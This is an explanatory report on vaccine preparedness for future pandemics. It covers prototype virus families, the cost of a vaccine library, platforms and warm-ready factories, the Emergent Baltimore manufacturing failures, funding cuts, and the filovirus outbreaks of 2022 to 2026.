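In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) put the design into an mRNA vaccine. They gave MERS-susceptible mice two injections three weeks apart, then a lethal dose of MERS virus four weeks after the second. Protection rose with the vaccine dose. Mice that received only 0.01 micrograms lost some weight and then recovered fully. After the RSV trial, it mattered that a dose too weak to protect the mice completely had not made the disease worse.

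When scientists released the sequence of the new coronavirus, Corbett and colleagues already had a design to copy. The dates below follow their count, which starts on 10 January 2020, a day earlier than CEPI's.

| Days after the sequence | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 1 | Designers put the two prolines at positions 986 and 987 of the new spike |
| Within 5 | Production of vaccine for human use begins |
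| 66 (16 March) | First volunteer receives the vaccine |
| 140 (29 May) | Phase 2 begins |

The designers changed two of the spike's 1,273 amino acids and went ahead before checking in the laboratory that the change worked on this virus. By the first injection, the team had confirmed that cells made the protein correctly and that mice produced antibodies to it.

The results with infected mice appeared in August 2020, when Phase 3 was already under way. Two doses of 1 microgram completely prevented the virus from multiplying in the lungs. Doses of 0.1 micrograms cut the amount of virus there about 100-fold, and doses of 0.01 micrograms cut it about threefold. Again, the researchers saw no sign that weak doses made the disease worse.

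### What researchers knew and what luck supplied

Before January 2020, researchers knew that the coronavirus spike protein was the right vaccine target and how to hold its shape. They also had evidence from mice that mRNA could deliver it. The design for the MERS spike was published in 2017, four years after researchers locked the RSV protein in shape, and applying that design to the new coronavirus took a day.

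Some of the rest was luck. Jerving (2024) points out in *How CEPI and its partners are using AI to prepare* that the virus came from a family scientists were already studying because of SARS and MERS. It even came from the same branch of that family. The two prolines worked on the first attempt. Regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease, and nobody could tell from mouse studies that antibodies against the spike would protect people as well as they did.

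Results from other COVID-19 vaccines make it hard to say how much the two proline mutations contributed. AstraZeneca's vaccine used the natural spike and still protected people well. CureVac's mRNA vaccine used the stabilised spike but was only 48% effective in its main trial. The vaccines also differed in dose and chemistry and were tested against different variants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the mutations. But the results do suggest that the mutations were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good vaccine.

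The time saved is easier to establish, but it came only at the start. Moderna's human trials and their review still took 277 days.

### Which viruses to study

NIAID started with the roughly 26 viral families known to infect people and sorted them by pandemic potential and by existing research and countermeasures. Ten families had high potential and too little research. Expert groups then proposed prototypes for each family and presented them at a workshop in November 2021. Cassetti and colleagues list the results, which are summarised here with some of the gaps the experts identified.

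| Viral family | Proposed prototypes | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arenaviruses | Lassa, Junín | How immunity protects; the best antigen design |
| Hantaviruses | Andes, Sin Nombre, Hantaan | Animal models; the role of the surface proteins |
| Nairoviruses | Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Hazara | Structure of the surface proteins |
| Peribunyaviruses | La Crosse, Cache Valley | How the viruses enter cells |
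| Phenuiviruses | Rift Valley fever, SFTS, Punta Toro | Animal models for viruses other than Rift Valley fever |
| Filoviruses | Ebola | Which animals carry the viruses; how they persist in survivors |
| Flaviviruses | West Nile, dengue type 2, tick-borne encephalitis | When antibodies make disease worse |
| Paramyxoviruses | Menangle, human parainfluenza 1/3, Cedar, canine distemper | Which antigens to target |
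| Picornaviruses | Enteroviruses A71 and D68, rhinovirus C, an echovirus | How immunity protects; antigen structures |
| Togaviruses | Chikungunya, Venezuelan equine encephalitis | The best antigen design |

For several of these families, researchers had not yet identified the right antigen or learned how the virus enters cells. Coronavirus researchers had done both years before COVID-19. *Viral Prototypes for Pandemic Preparedness* (2023), a commentary from NIAID staff, acknowledges that the field is less prepared for other families of pandemic concern.

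NIAID left coronaviruses and the influenza family off its list because it already had large programmes for them. It also left out the poxviruses, which it judged to have low or moderate pandemic potential and to be well studied already. The WHO later declared international emergencies over mpox, which is caused by a poxvirus, in 2022 and 2024. The omission did less harm than it might have because smallpox research had already produced vaccines that work against mpox.

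CEPI takes a broader approach. It expects the next Disease X to come from one of about 25 viral families and wants a vaccine library, a collection of designs, data and tested candidates, that covers as many of them as possible. The WHO's 2024 list is broader still, based on an expert review of 28 viral families and a group of bacteria. It separates priority pathogens, such as Lassa and Nipah, from prototypes that stand in for their relatives. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, the WHO and CEPI called for research on whole families whatever their apparent pandemic risk, according to the WHO Bulletin's *Public health round-up* (2024).

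In *Pandemic Vaccines* (2020), Florian Krammer, a vaccine researcher in New York, worries most about viruses that spread between people through the air, because they are hard to stop with measures other than vaccines. By that standard, much of NIAID's list looks less urgent, because ticks, mosquitoes or rodents spread many of its viruses. Respiratory spread was one of the experts' reasons for choosing prototypes in only two families, the paramyxoviruses and picornaviruses.

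NIAID would reply that its plan covers epidemics as well as pandemics, and Zika and chikungunya have shown how much damage mosquito-borne viruses can do. But for the narrower purpose of the 100 Days Mission, Krammer's criterion seems the better guide to what to fund first, because health workers have other ways to slow a virus that needs mosquitoes to spread.

### What a full library would cost

Krammer proposes selecting 50 to 100 viruses, taking a vaccine against each through Phase 1 and 2 trials, and storing some doses. At $20–30 million per vaccine, the programme would cost $1–3 billion.

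*Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas, Thanh Le and colleagues, 2018) suggests the cost would be much higher. It draws on 138 cost figures from developers and CEPI's own records, and identifies 224 vaccine candidates against 11 epidemic diseases. Taking one candidate from animal studies to the end of Phase 2a cost $31–68 million if nothing failed. When the cost of failed candidates is included, getting at least one vaccine that far cost $319–469 million on average.

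The table multiplies these figures by the size of the library.

| Vaccines in the library | Krammer: $20–30 million each | Gouglas and colleagues, no failures: $31–68 million each | Gouglas and colleagues, with failures: $319–469 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (about one per family) | $0.5–0.8 billion | $0.8–1.7 billion | $8.0–11.7 billion |
| 50 | $1.0–1.5 billion | $1.6–3.4 billion | $16.0–23.5 billion |
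| 100 | $2.0–3.0 billion | $3.1–6.8 billion | $31.9–46.9 billion |

Failure explains most of the gap. Gouglas and colleagues collected published estimates of how often vaccines pass each stage: 41–57% for animal studies, 50–90% for Phase 1 and 22–79% for Phase 2. Multiplying the lowest figures gives a 4.5% chance of passing all three stages, and multiplying the highest gives about 40%. Krammer's budget for 100 candidates might therefore produce 5 to 40 that work well enough to keep. *Vaccine Finance and Epidemic Risk* (IMF F&D, 2020) puts the research cost of a successful vaccine, including the cost of failures, at roughly $200–500 million, which also suggests Krammer's total is too low.

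However, the largest figures in the table may be too high. Some candidates are already partway through testing, and starting from Phase 2 costs only $84–112 million per success. For all 11 diseases together, Gouglas and colleagues estimate a minimum of $2.8–3.7 billion, or about $250–340 million each. Failures should also become rarer if a design that works for one virus carries over to its relatives, which is the reason for choosing prototypes. But Gouglas and colleagues' figures leave out basic laboratory research, which the neglected families need a lot of.

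A reasonable planning figure for one tested vaccine per virus family is therefore about $10 billion in total, with a wide margin of error. Over the ten to twenty years that Graham and Corbett had in mind, that is $0.5–1 billion a year. CEPI is asking for about $0.7 billion a year for all its work.

### Where knowledge carries over and where it fails

Betacoronaviruses are the clearest success, since the same two-proline change worked on the spikes of four of them. But they are only one branch of the coronavirus family, and much of the evidence that knowledge transfers across a family comes from single branches like this one. The RSV work shows that knowledge can also transfer between families when two proteins work in the same way. The link between RSV and coronaviruses mattered most for COVID-19, and a funder who looked only within families would have missed it.

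Paramyxoviruses are a harder case. The family includes measles, one of the most contagious human viruses, and Nipah, one of the deadliest. Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian argue in *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (2021) that methods for stabilising Nipah's proteins could also work for its closest relatives, the henipaviruses, and perhaps for other paramyxoviruses. According to *The 100 Days Mission*, CEPI was less confident about paramyxoviruses in 2024 than about coronaviruses or poxviruses because the family is so large and genetically diverse. Its size and diversity are one reason the NIAID experts chose a prototype from each of several branches.

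Knowing a virus family well does not guarantee a vaccine for each member. Cassetti and colleagues gave filoviruses their top rating for knowledge of vaccines and antibodies, in animals and in people. Yet Bundibugyo virus, a filovirus, had no licensed vaccine when its 2026 epidemic began.

HIV is a more serious problem for the theory. Its surface protein is a class I fusion protein, like the coronavirus spike, and few viruses have been studied as much. NIAID placed its family, the retroviruses, among the families with high existing resources. Yet more than forty years after scientists identified HIV, no HIV vaccine has reached the market.

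HIV mutates so quickly within a single patient that antibodies rarely keep up with it, and a coat of sugar molecules hides much of its surface protein. It also copies itself into its host's DNA, so a vaccine has to stop the infection almost at once. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, whereas most people recover from COVID-19. Natural recovery shows that the human immune system can defeat a virus, so it is a useful early clue to whether a prototype design could work.

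A vaccine can do harm even when it raises plenty of antibodies, as happened with dengue. The virus has four main types, and infection with one gives lasting protection mainly against that type. Antibodies from the first infection can bind to another type without disabling it and help it enter immune cells, which makes severe illness more likely. In 2017 Sanofi disclosed that its dengue vaccine raised the risk of severe disease in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. By then, the Philippines had given it to more than 800,000 children.

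A developer who adapted a vaccine design from one flavivirus for another could run into the same problem, and measuring antibody levels in an early trial would not reveal it. Regulators therefore have good reason to be more wary of a 100-day authorisation for a flavivirus vaccine than for a new coronavirus vaccine.

### Threats outside the listed families

All these plans assume that the next pandemic will come from a known viral family. Recent outbreaks support this assumption, since SARS, MERS, Zika, Ebola and pandemic influenza all came from known families. But Graham and Corbett note that of the more than 100 viral families scientists have described, only 25 are known to infect people. Some of the others may also be able to infect people.

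A list of prototype pathogens drawn up in 1979 could easily have left out retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. HIV was by then already starting one of the deadliest pandemics of the century, but scientists first described a retrovirus that causes human disease in 1980 and didn't isolate HIV until 1983. The catalogue of human viruses is much more complete today, so such a surprise is less likely, though nobody can estimate the probability well.

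NIAID's plan covers only viruses, although it accepts that bacteria and fungi could also cause an emergency. Prototype research would help much less against a bacterium, which has thousands of proteins and often needs a different kind of vaccine. Someone could also deliberately make a virus with changes to the parts of its surface that known antibodies recognise. Prototype research would still help if the virus belonged to a studied family, because developers would know which protein to target and how to stabilise its shape.

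### The risk of the research itself

Prototype research can also create danger. Many of the chosen viruses must be studied in laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of containment. Accidents still happen, as when SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004. Graham and Corbett also want more searches for new viruses in bats, rodents, mosquitoes and ticks. These searches can expose field workers to viruses that might never have reached people, and a published ranking of the most dangerous ones could help someone plan an attack.

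Supporters can answer that much of the work does not need a dangerous live virus. Structural biologists can study one protein on its own. Blood tests often use pseudoviruses, particles that carry the virus's entry protein but cannot spread from cell to cell. NIAID's experts chose Hazara virus as a stand-in for its deadly relative, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, because researchers can study Hazara at biosafety level 2.

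This answer is good for antigen design but weaker for tests of protection, which eventually require infecting animals with the real pathogen or a close copy. It does not cover searches for new viruses. Funders could reasonably support the protein work in every virus family and ask for a separate justification before paying for the rest.

### NIAID's programme and CEPI's library since 2021

The American programme had funding problems from the start. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, was confident it would get enough money and expected research to begin in 2022, but Quartz later reported that the government had not yet released the funds needed to complete the programme.

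The US government then shifted towards an older kind of vaccine. In May 2025 the health department announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole, chemically inactivated viruses, starting with influenza and coronaviruses. Three months later the department cancelled 22 mRNA projects.

Whole-virus vaccines have the advantage of exposing the immune system to many parts of the virus instead of one. But Cassetti and colleagues at NIAID had warned in 2022 that some older methods, including chemical inactivation with formalin, are hard to adapt to related viruses and to scale up in an emergency. Manufacturers also have to grow each new virus before they can inactivate it. A programme that starts with influenza and coronaviruses does little to prepare for the ten virus families that NIAID had identified as neglected.

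By July 2024, CEPI had made the most progress on a few virus families in its library. For arenaviruses, it was funding several Lassa vaccines, one of them in mid-stage human trials, and early work on prototype vaccines against Junín virus. Three CEPI-supported Nipah vaccines had entered human trials. Researchers were also testing whether part of a horse vaccine against Hendra, a relative of Nipah, could protect people.

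CEPI also pays for AI tools that design vaccine proteins. One group, led by the Houston Methodist Research Institute, works on arenaviruses and paramyxoviruses. Jimmy Gollihar, who heads the laboratory there, told Jerving that each pathogen has more than a billion possible antigens. The group gives a neural network the three-dimensional coordinates of a protein, and the network predicts which amino acid changes would make the protein more stable and trigger protective antibodies. Researchers working on the MERS spike had to find such changes largely by hand.

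The quality of these designs depends on earlier measurements. In 2024 Gollihar's group had plenty of data on coronaviruses but little on Nipah, and was running its own experiments to fill the gap. Design is also cheap compared with testing. Promising proteins still have to go through laboratory, animal and human tests, where Gouglas and colleagues found the large costs. AI would therefore save the most money by reducing the number of candidates that fail in those tests, which faster design alone would not do.

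In-Kyu Yoon, CEPI's acting head of research and development, told Jerving in March 2024 that within two years, with luck, researchers might be able to develop a vaccine in 100 days. In its 2026 report, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat still judged the target out of reach in many areas.

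## Vaccine platforms and factories kept ready between outbreaks

With a good prototype, researchers can design a new vaccine in a day or two. Making doses takes weeks or months, depending on the vaccine platform and on whether a factory with trained staff is available. CEPI's plan allows about 30 days in total for the design and the first batch.

### How the three main platforms work

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions inside tiny fatty particles. Production starts from a DNA template that encodes the antigen. Enzymes copy the template into mRNA without living cells, and technicians then purify the mRNA and wrap it in the particles. mRNA molecules behave much alike whatever protein they encode, so a factory can use nearly the same process for a new virus. Anyadiegwu, Hesselink and Kromann of CEPI explain in *The Need for Manufacturing Speed* that making the DNA template is the slow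 part. Manufacturers usually grow it in bacteria, so they have to pick a productive strain, set up a tested bank of frozen cells, and remove bacterial DNA, proteins and toxins.

A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus, the vector, to carry the antigen's gene into the body. The best-known vector is ChAdOx1, which the University of Oxford made from a chimpanzee adenovirus, from a group of viruses that mostly cause colds. Its designers removed genes it needs to multiply and added the gene for the antigen. Factories grow the vector in cells that make up for the missing genes, so it can multiply there but not in a vaccinated person. For each new pathogen, the manufacturer first needs a seed stock, a small, thoroughly tested supply of the new vector used to infect the production cells.

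A protein vaccine contains the antigen itself, usually with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Manufacturers insert the antigen's gene into living cells, often from hamsters or insects, and harvest the protein the cells make. To keep batches consistent, they normally search for one highly productive cell and grow all the others from it. With mammalian cells, this takes four to six months. Proteins also vary in shape and stability, so a purification method that works for one may damage another.

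| Platform | What stays the same | What changes for a new pathogen | Slowest production step | Storage of the COVID-19 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Enzymes, fatty particles, most equipment | The genetic instructions | Growing the DNA template in bacteria | Frozen, at first near −70 °C for Pfizer's and −20 °C for Moderna's |
| Viral vector | Carrier virus, production cells | The inserted gene | Making and testing the seed stock | Refrigerator |
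| Protein | Type of cell, adjuvant | The gene, the cell line and often the purification | Developing the cell line | Refrigerator |

CEPI has funded feasibility projects on each of these slow steps. DNA Script, a biotechnology company, is automating the production of synthetic DNA, which would remove the need for bacteria. Afrigen in South Africa is making a Rift Valley fever vaccine with both kinds of DNA to compare them. For proteins, manufacturers can use a mixed pool of cells instead of the descendants of a single cell. Some companies did this with COVID-19 antibody drugs and had material for early trials within 5 months instead of the usual 12 to 14. Manufacturers can also extract the protein-making machinery from cells and store it. Anyadiegwu and colleagues think one such system, based on plant cells, might produce trial doses in 20 to 40 days.

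CEPI also rates platforms on how ready they are for an outbreak, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concludes from those ratings that no platform suits every situation. For example, mRNA vaccines are the fastest to adapt, but their need for cold storage makes them the hardest to deliver to rural clinics without reliable electricity. CEPI is supporting dried and heat-stable mRNA vaccines, but many such innovations have not yet reached human trials.

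### From genetic sequence to released dose

Production follows roughly the same order on every platform:

1. Researchers turn the pathogen's genetic sequence into a vaccine design.
2. The manufacturer makes the starting material, which is a DNA template, a seed stock or a cell line.
3. The factory produces and purifies the active ingredient in bulk. The industry calls this the drug substance.
4. A filling plant, often at another site, mixes the final formulation and puts it into sterile vials. The result is the drug product.
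5. Laboratories test samples of the bulk material and the vials.
6. Quality staff check the records of every step, and only then may the batch leave the plant.

Filling vials is a separate bottleneck. A single microbe can spoil a vial, so filling lines run in very clean rooms with specially trained operators. In a pandemic, every vaccine maker needs these lines at once, along with the same glass vials and stoppers.

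Testing can take as long as production. In the standard sterility test, technicians try to grow microbes from the product for up to 14 days, nearly half the month CEPI allows for the whole opening stage. Faster tests look for a chemical that living cells use as fuel. Potency tests, which check that the antigen is still intact enough to provoke an immune response, normally need antibodies against that antigen. Nobody has these for a new virus unless they were made in earlier work on a related virus, so CEPI wants potency tests that work for any antigen.

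Manufacturers can overlap some of these steps, for example by filling vials before tests on the bulk material are complete, if someone accepts the cost of throwing the vials away should the material fail. Anyadiegwu and colleagues cite an unpublished Oxford proposal that would cut the manufacturing timeline for a ChAdOx1 vaccine to 45 days. That would be faster than current practice but still two weeks longer than CEPI's plan allows.

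### What the Serum Institute's lead times measure

The Serum Institute of India, which makes ChAdOx1 vaccines under an agreement with Oxford, has the best record of fast production for outbreaks. It produced a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 16 days in 2025 and a Bundibugyo vaccine in two weeks in 2026, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). CEPI's chart of these lead times also includes the institute's vaccine for the 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, which like Bundibugyo is a relative of Ebola, but gives no figure for it. That vaccine must have taken more than 16 days, because CEPI calls the Rift Valley fever run the previous record, and it apparently took no more than 70, where the chart's scale ends.

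These achievements cover only a small part of the work. The chart covers only the time to make the drug substance, so it leaves out filling and final testing. The two weeks for Bundibugyo began only after the institute had received the essential materials, so they exclude designing the vaccine and preparing the starting material. The figures are also for batches used in clinical trials, which may need only hundreds or thousands of doses.

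The first volunteer received the ChAdOx1 vaccine within 12 weeks. Making the drug substance took 14 days, about a sixth of that time, so halving the production time would have saved a week at most. Moderna's mRNA vaccine against the same virus took 13 weeks to reach its first volunteer, although mRNA is supposed to be the fastest platform. In 2020 Moderna had needed about nine weeks from the publication of the coronavirus sequence. These periods may not all start at quite the same point, but the comparison suggests that production was no longer the main thing delaying the trials.

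### Why idle factories lose their readiness

A government that kept a vaccine factory closed until an emergency would not get vaccine quickly. Operators who work in sterile rooms get out of practice or leave for other jobs. Enzymes, filters and the plastic bags that line modern production tanks expire, and replacements can take a long time to reach manufacturers in poorer countries. Instruments need recalibrating, and a regulator that last inspected the plant years ago will want to inspect it again. By then the equipment may suit a vaccine that nobody makes any more. The Secretariat therefore says that plants without routine production cannot maintain the readiness, skills or regulatory standing needed in a crisis.

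CEPI uses the term **warm-ready** for a platform that a manufacturer keeps staffed, supplied and in regular use so it can switch to a new product within days. Funders can pay for this in three ways, which they often combine.

Under a reservation contract, a government pays a company a regular fee to keep some of its capacity available. The buyer gets priority in an emergency without having to own a factory. But between emergencies the company earns the same fee however well its staff are trained, so the buyer has to keep checking that the company is ready. The fee may also be too small. The Pentagon built its own plant for medical defences, and the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's upkeep payments did not fully cover the contractor's running costs. The contractor had begun looking for other paid work to fill the gap.

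Routine production solves more of the problem because customers pay for the staff and the plant gets its regulatory approvals by making real products. Sanofi has built factories in France and Singapore that can make up to four vaccines or other biological medicines at once and switch between products in less than two weeks, where switching normally takes months. R3 Global, a project that the charity Wellcome Leap started with CEPI and the British and Singaporean governments, plans small RNA factories that would make medicines such as cancer treatments between outbreaks. The drawback is that a busy factory has no spare capacity, so in an emergency it has to stop making something that other patients need. Somebody has to decide in advance which product that will be.

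Drills test whether factories are ready. The most convincing drill is making an actual batch of a new vaccine under time pressure. The Serum Institute has done this for three outbreaks in five years, and practice is probably one reason it has become faster. Finance ministries need practice too. During South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025, deputy finance ministers and officials ran a simulated pandemic, which exposed gaps in the funding available at the very start of an outbreak.

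### The US reserve centres and the Baltimore plant

The United States tried to build a reserve of this kind before COVID-19. In 2012 the health department set up three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing, meant to produce vaccines and drugs quickly in an emergency. Texas A&M University (working with GlaxoSmithKline), Novartis and Emergent BioSolutions led them, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergency flu vaccine manufacturing site will be online by 2017*. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014) reports nearly $440 million in contracts over two years for the centres and a separate network of vial-filling plants, and concludes that it was too soon to tell whether the spending had worked.

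The centres then had little large-scale work. Before COVID-19, the government paid them to make small batches for other manufacturers, according to HSToday's report on a later GAO audit. This work kept some people employed but gave them little practice running a plant at full commercial scale.

In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The contract required Emergent to keep the reserved capacity "in a state of readiness". The most detailed account of what happened next is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report for two Democratic-led committees of the House of Representatives. The report is plainly hostile to the Trump administration, which had signed the contract, but its main facts look solid because it draws heavily on Emergent's emails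 and on briefings from the regulator and both vaccine companies.

On 1 April 2020, less than eight weeks before the award, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that buys medical defences, found substantial evidence that Emergent's plant in the Bayview district of Baltimore was breaking manufacturing rules. An FDA inspection the same month found that workers had not been trained for their specific tasks and that the plant did too little to keep products apart. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that he had been warning senior executives about quality "for a few years".

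Emergent signed contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. It began commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before fixing the problems. The company told the government that most of its new staff were temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience. By the end of November, microbes had ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who partly blamed poor cleaning and saw one worker without a hair net and another sitting on the floor.

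In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured Emergent's Baltimore plant, employees took warning tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson material and put them back that evening. On 5 March, Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result for a batch made the month before. The batch turned out to contain AstraZeneca's viral vector, because workers had not decontaminated themselves or disposed of waste properly. Emergent told AstraZeneca and the health department three weeks later. In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and suspended Johnson & Johnson's.

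The FDA let production resume that summer, but in August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that the last doses from the restarted lines were unusable too. European, Canadian and South African regulators had found that the plant did not meet their standards. The table combines the committees' figures, in millions of doses.

| When the plant made them | Failed on quality | Expired in quarantine | Released for use |
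|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2021 | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 225 | 0 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the plant's output was therefore lost. The health department cancelled the contract in November 2021 after paying $330 million. It did not ask for the money back because the FDA had released some of the doses.

Bad management at one company explains part of the failure, and nobody can prove that busier reserve centres would have done better. But two features of the arrangement made failure more likely. First, the government paid for readiness without acting on its own inspectors' evidence that the plant wasn't ready. Robert Kadlec, the official then in charge of preparedness, later told the Select Subcommittee that he had not seen the findings before the award. Second, the reserve centres were meant to handle many products, which is riskier than making a single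 product when staff are inexperienced. Two viral vectors made in the same plant can contaminate each other, and preventing that depends on strict routines that new temporary workers had not learned. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre, admitted that his agency had been wrong to assume that an experienced company could simply move ahead.

In its later audit, the GAO recommended that the programme's replacement include a systematic way for the health department to assess known risks. That is sensible, though inspectors in Baltimore had already identified most of the risks. Future contracts would be better if they linked payment to passing inspections and to producing acceptable batches when ordered without notice.

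### Reserved capacity in Europe and CEPI's network

The European Union also uses reservation contracts, through a scheme called EU FAB. The European Commission pays vaccine makers to keep production lines available and gets priority on them in an emergency. According to the Secretariat, the scheme now covers up to 325 million doses of vaccines and other medical products, on several kinds of production line. These companies already make vaccines, so their staff should have more current experience than Emergent's did. But no pandemic has yet tested whether they could deliver that many doses while keeping up their other work.

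CEPI has instead linked manufacturers close to where outbreaks tend to start. Members of its network include the Serum Institute, Aspen in South Africa, the Institut Pasteur de Dakar in Senegal and Bio Farma in Indonesia. The manufacturing network is one of six that CEPI activated within three days of the Bundibugyo emergency being declared. The others cover laboratories, animal studies, epidemiology, trials and regulation.

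The weak points were outside the factories. CEPI had to find new partners for animal studies because its network had too little of the specific capacity it needed. Laboratories had the right tests and blood samples from Ebola survivors, but moving the samples across borders required agreements nobody had negotiated in advance. A researcher at the Uganda Virus Research Institute, which had its own samples and tests, said the team would have been "just observing" without them.

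Not every platform had been kept ready. Some candidates used rVSV, a livestock virus that also carries the antigen in Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus. It is the only platform with strong evidence of protecting people from any Ebola disease. Yet on day 100 of the emergency, Hilleman Laboratories in Singapore was still preparing to take over the production process for one of the rVSV candidates, while the ChAdOx1 and mRNA vaccines were already in human trials. The platforms that were most ready were those that companies and funders had kept using since COVID-19. A funder that wants the best vaccine for each viral family, and not just the first, would have to keep several platforms ready, at several times the cost.

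### From the first dose to enough doses

The Center for Global Development's proposed "second 100 days" would set a deadline for making enough doses, paying for them and getting them to people everywhere. Current reserve capacity would not meet it. Moderna's new plants in Britain and Canada can make up to 250 million and 100 million doses a year. If both ran at full capacity from day 100 and EU FAB's suppliers delivered all 325 million of their doses by day 200, the total would be about 420 million, enough to give one dose to 5% of the world's population. Other manufacturers could add a great deal by converting their lines, as they did in 2021, but the conversion took many months then, and countries that had paid early were served first.

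The location of factories also affects who gets doses, because governments can restrict exports in an emergency. Manufacturers in Africa supply 1% of the continent's vaccine demand, according to the Secretariat, compared with 29% in South-East Asia and 25% in Latin America. African governments want to reach 60% by 2040. Ten manufacturers in six African countries have vaccine plants or could have them, and five of them have signed or begun agreements to receive a production technology from another company. An international programme has also passed mRNA methods to 11 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries.

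New factories need customers once they open, and Latin America has had more success in finding them. The Pan American Health Organization buys vaccines in bulk for its member states and changed its rules to favour producers in the region. Their share of the vaccines it buys rose from less than 1% in 2020 to almost a quarter. These routine orders keep a plant running at little extra cost to preparedness budgets, although buyers may have to pay more than the largest Asian manufacturers charge.

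Early money matters as much, since manufacturers will not scale up for countries that cannot yet pay. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, now has a $500 million fund for the first days of an emergency and can draw on $2 billion in credit from development banks. Within 33 days of the international declaration of the 2024 mpox emergency, it approved up to $50 million to buy and deliver 500,000 doses. That was quick for international aid, but the same wait would use up a third of the time in a second 100-day period before anyone had shipped a dose.

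Countries also still disagree about how to share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and what they should receive in return, such as vaccines. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, cannot take effect until they settle an annex on these terms. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that negotiations were gridlocked in October 2026. The head of the WHO's emergencies programme called for a deal by May 2027. Until there is a deal, a country that quickly shares a new virus has no general guarantee that its people will get any of the resulting vaccine.

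### Who pays for readiness

CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 would fund vaccines for the most dangerous viral families, fast vaccine platforms, and networks of laboratories, factories and regulators. In September 2026, Norway, Britain and Ethiopia pledged a total of $240 million, just under a tenth of the additional $2.5 billion CEPI was seeking.

According to the Secretariat's January 2026 report, research funding in the 2024 financial year fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases it had tracked before. Funding for vaccine research as a whole fell by only 8%, but this apparent stability was fragile because it relied on a $382 million increase from BARDA, the US agency that had inspected the Baltimore plant, to offset a $342 million cut by industry.

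In August 2025 BARDA cancelled the 22 mRNA projects, including Emory University's inhalable powdered mRNA vaccine, which might have avoided needles and freezers. The United States also closed Project NextGen, its programme for better COVID-19 vaccines, and a set of research centres for antiviral drugs. The dismantling of its aid agency, USAID, put at risk support for CEPI that had been worth $150 million over three years. The Secretariat found no other government replacing the American money. Britain, France and Germany were also making cuts.

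Work on mRNA continued after the cancellations. Moderna has opened plants in three countries outside the United States, and CEPI funded the mRNA vaccine that went into a Bundibugyo trial within 13 weeks. But the Bundibugyo response relied on knowledge and equipment from before the cuts. The United States accounted for 72% of mRNA candidates in human trials, so the cuts are more likely to cause a shortage several years from now of new designs and of the easily stored versions that poorer countries need.

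Money is only part of what is missing, as the systems for activating a response quickly also remain under-tested, according to the Secretariat. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), by Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, draws a similar conclusion from interviews and a simulated emergency. The study, from CEPI, Brown University's Pandemic Center and the research organisation RAND, finds that civilian and military organisations already have many of the necessary capabilities, but that nobody finances, connects or practises them well enough to use them quickly. Its main financial proposal is a standing arrangement for at-risk manufacturing, in which governments agree before an emergency who will bear the loss if a vaccine fails.

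The study suggests that defence ministries provide some of the money. At the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives made the same case, calling preparedness "biodefence". The appeal makes sense, since Britain is cutting foreign aid partly to spend more on defence, and armies do need protection from epidemics. However, CEPI and the companies stand to gain from larger budgets, and military funding could make access to vaccines less equal. A defence ministry that has paid for a factory will probably expect the first doses for its own forces. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues want governments to agree before the next emergency on what priority soldiers will have for vaccines.

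## What happened in the outbreaks of 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have had outbreaks of filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola) that had no licensed vaccine. These outbreaks are the best real test so far of the 100 Days Mission, but a fairly easy one, because researchers had worked on filoviruses for decades and already knew which antigen to use.

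### Three outbreaks and the doses made before them

In the first three outbreaks, the speed of the response depended mostly on whether someone had already put a candidate vaccine into vials.

| Outbreak | Declared | First trial dose | Days | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda | 20 September 2022 | None in time (doses arrived on day 79) | – | 142 |
| Marburg virus, Rwanda | 27 September 2024 | 6 October 2024 | 9 | 66 |
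| Sudan virus, Uganda | 30 January 2025 | 3 February 2025 | 4 | 12 |

When Sudan virus broke out in Uganda in 2022, developers had several candidate vaccines, but much of the material was frozen in bulk and still had to be put into vials and tested. The first 1,200 doses arrived on 8 December, a week after the last known patient had left hospital, so there were no new contacts to enrol in a trial. Isolation, contact tracing and a lockdown of two districts had stopped the outbreak without a vaccine.

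Rwanda was luckier, because the Sabin Vaccine Institute, a non-profit in Washington, was developing a Marburg vaccine and had finished doses available. About 700 doses arrived eight days after Rwanda declared its outbreak. Most of the patients were health workers, and Rwanda began vaccinating other health workers the day after the doses arrived. It understandably vaccinated all its volunteers straight away, which left researchers with no unvaccinated group for comparison.

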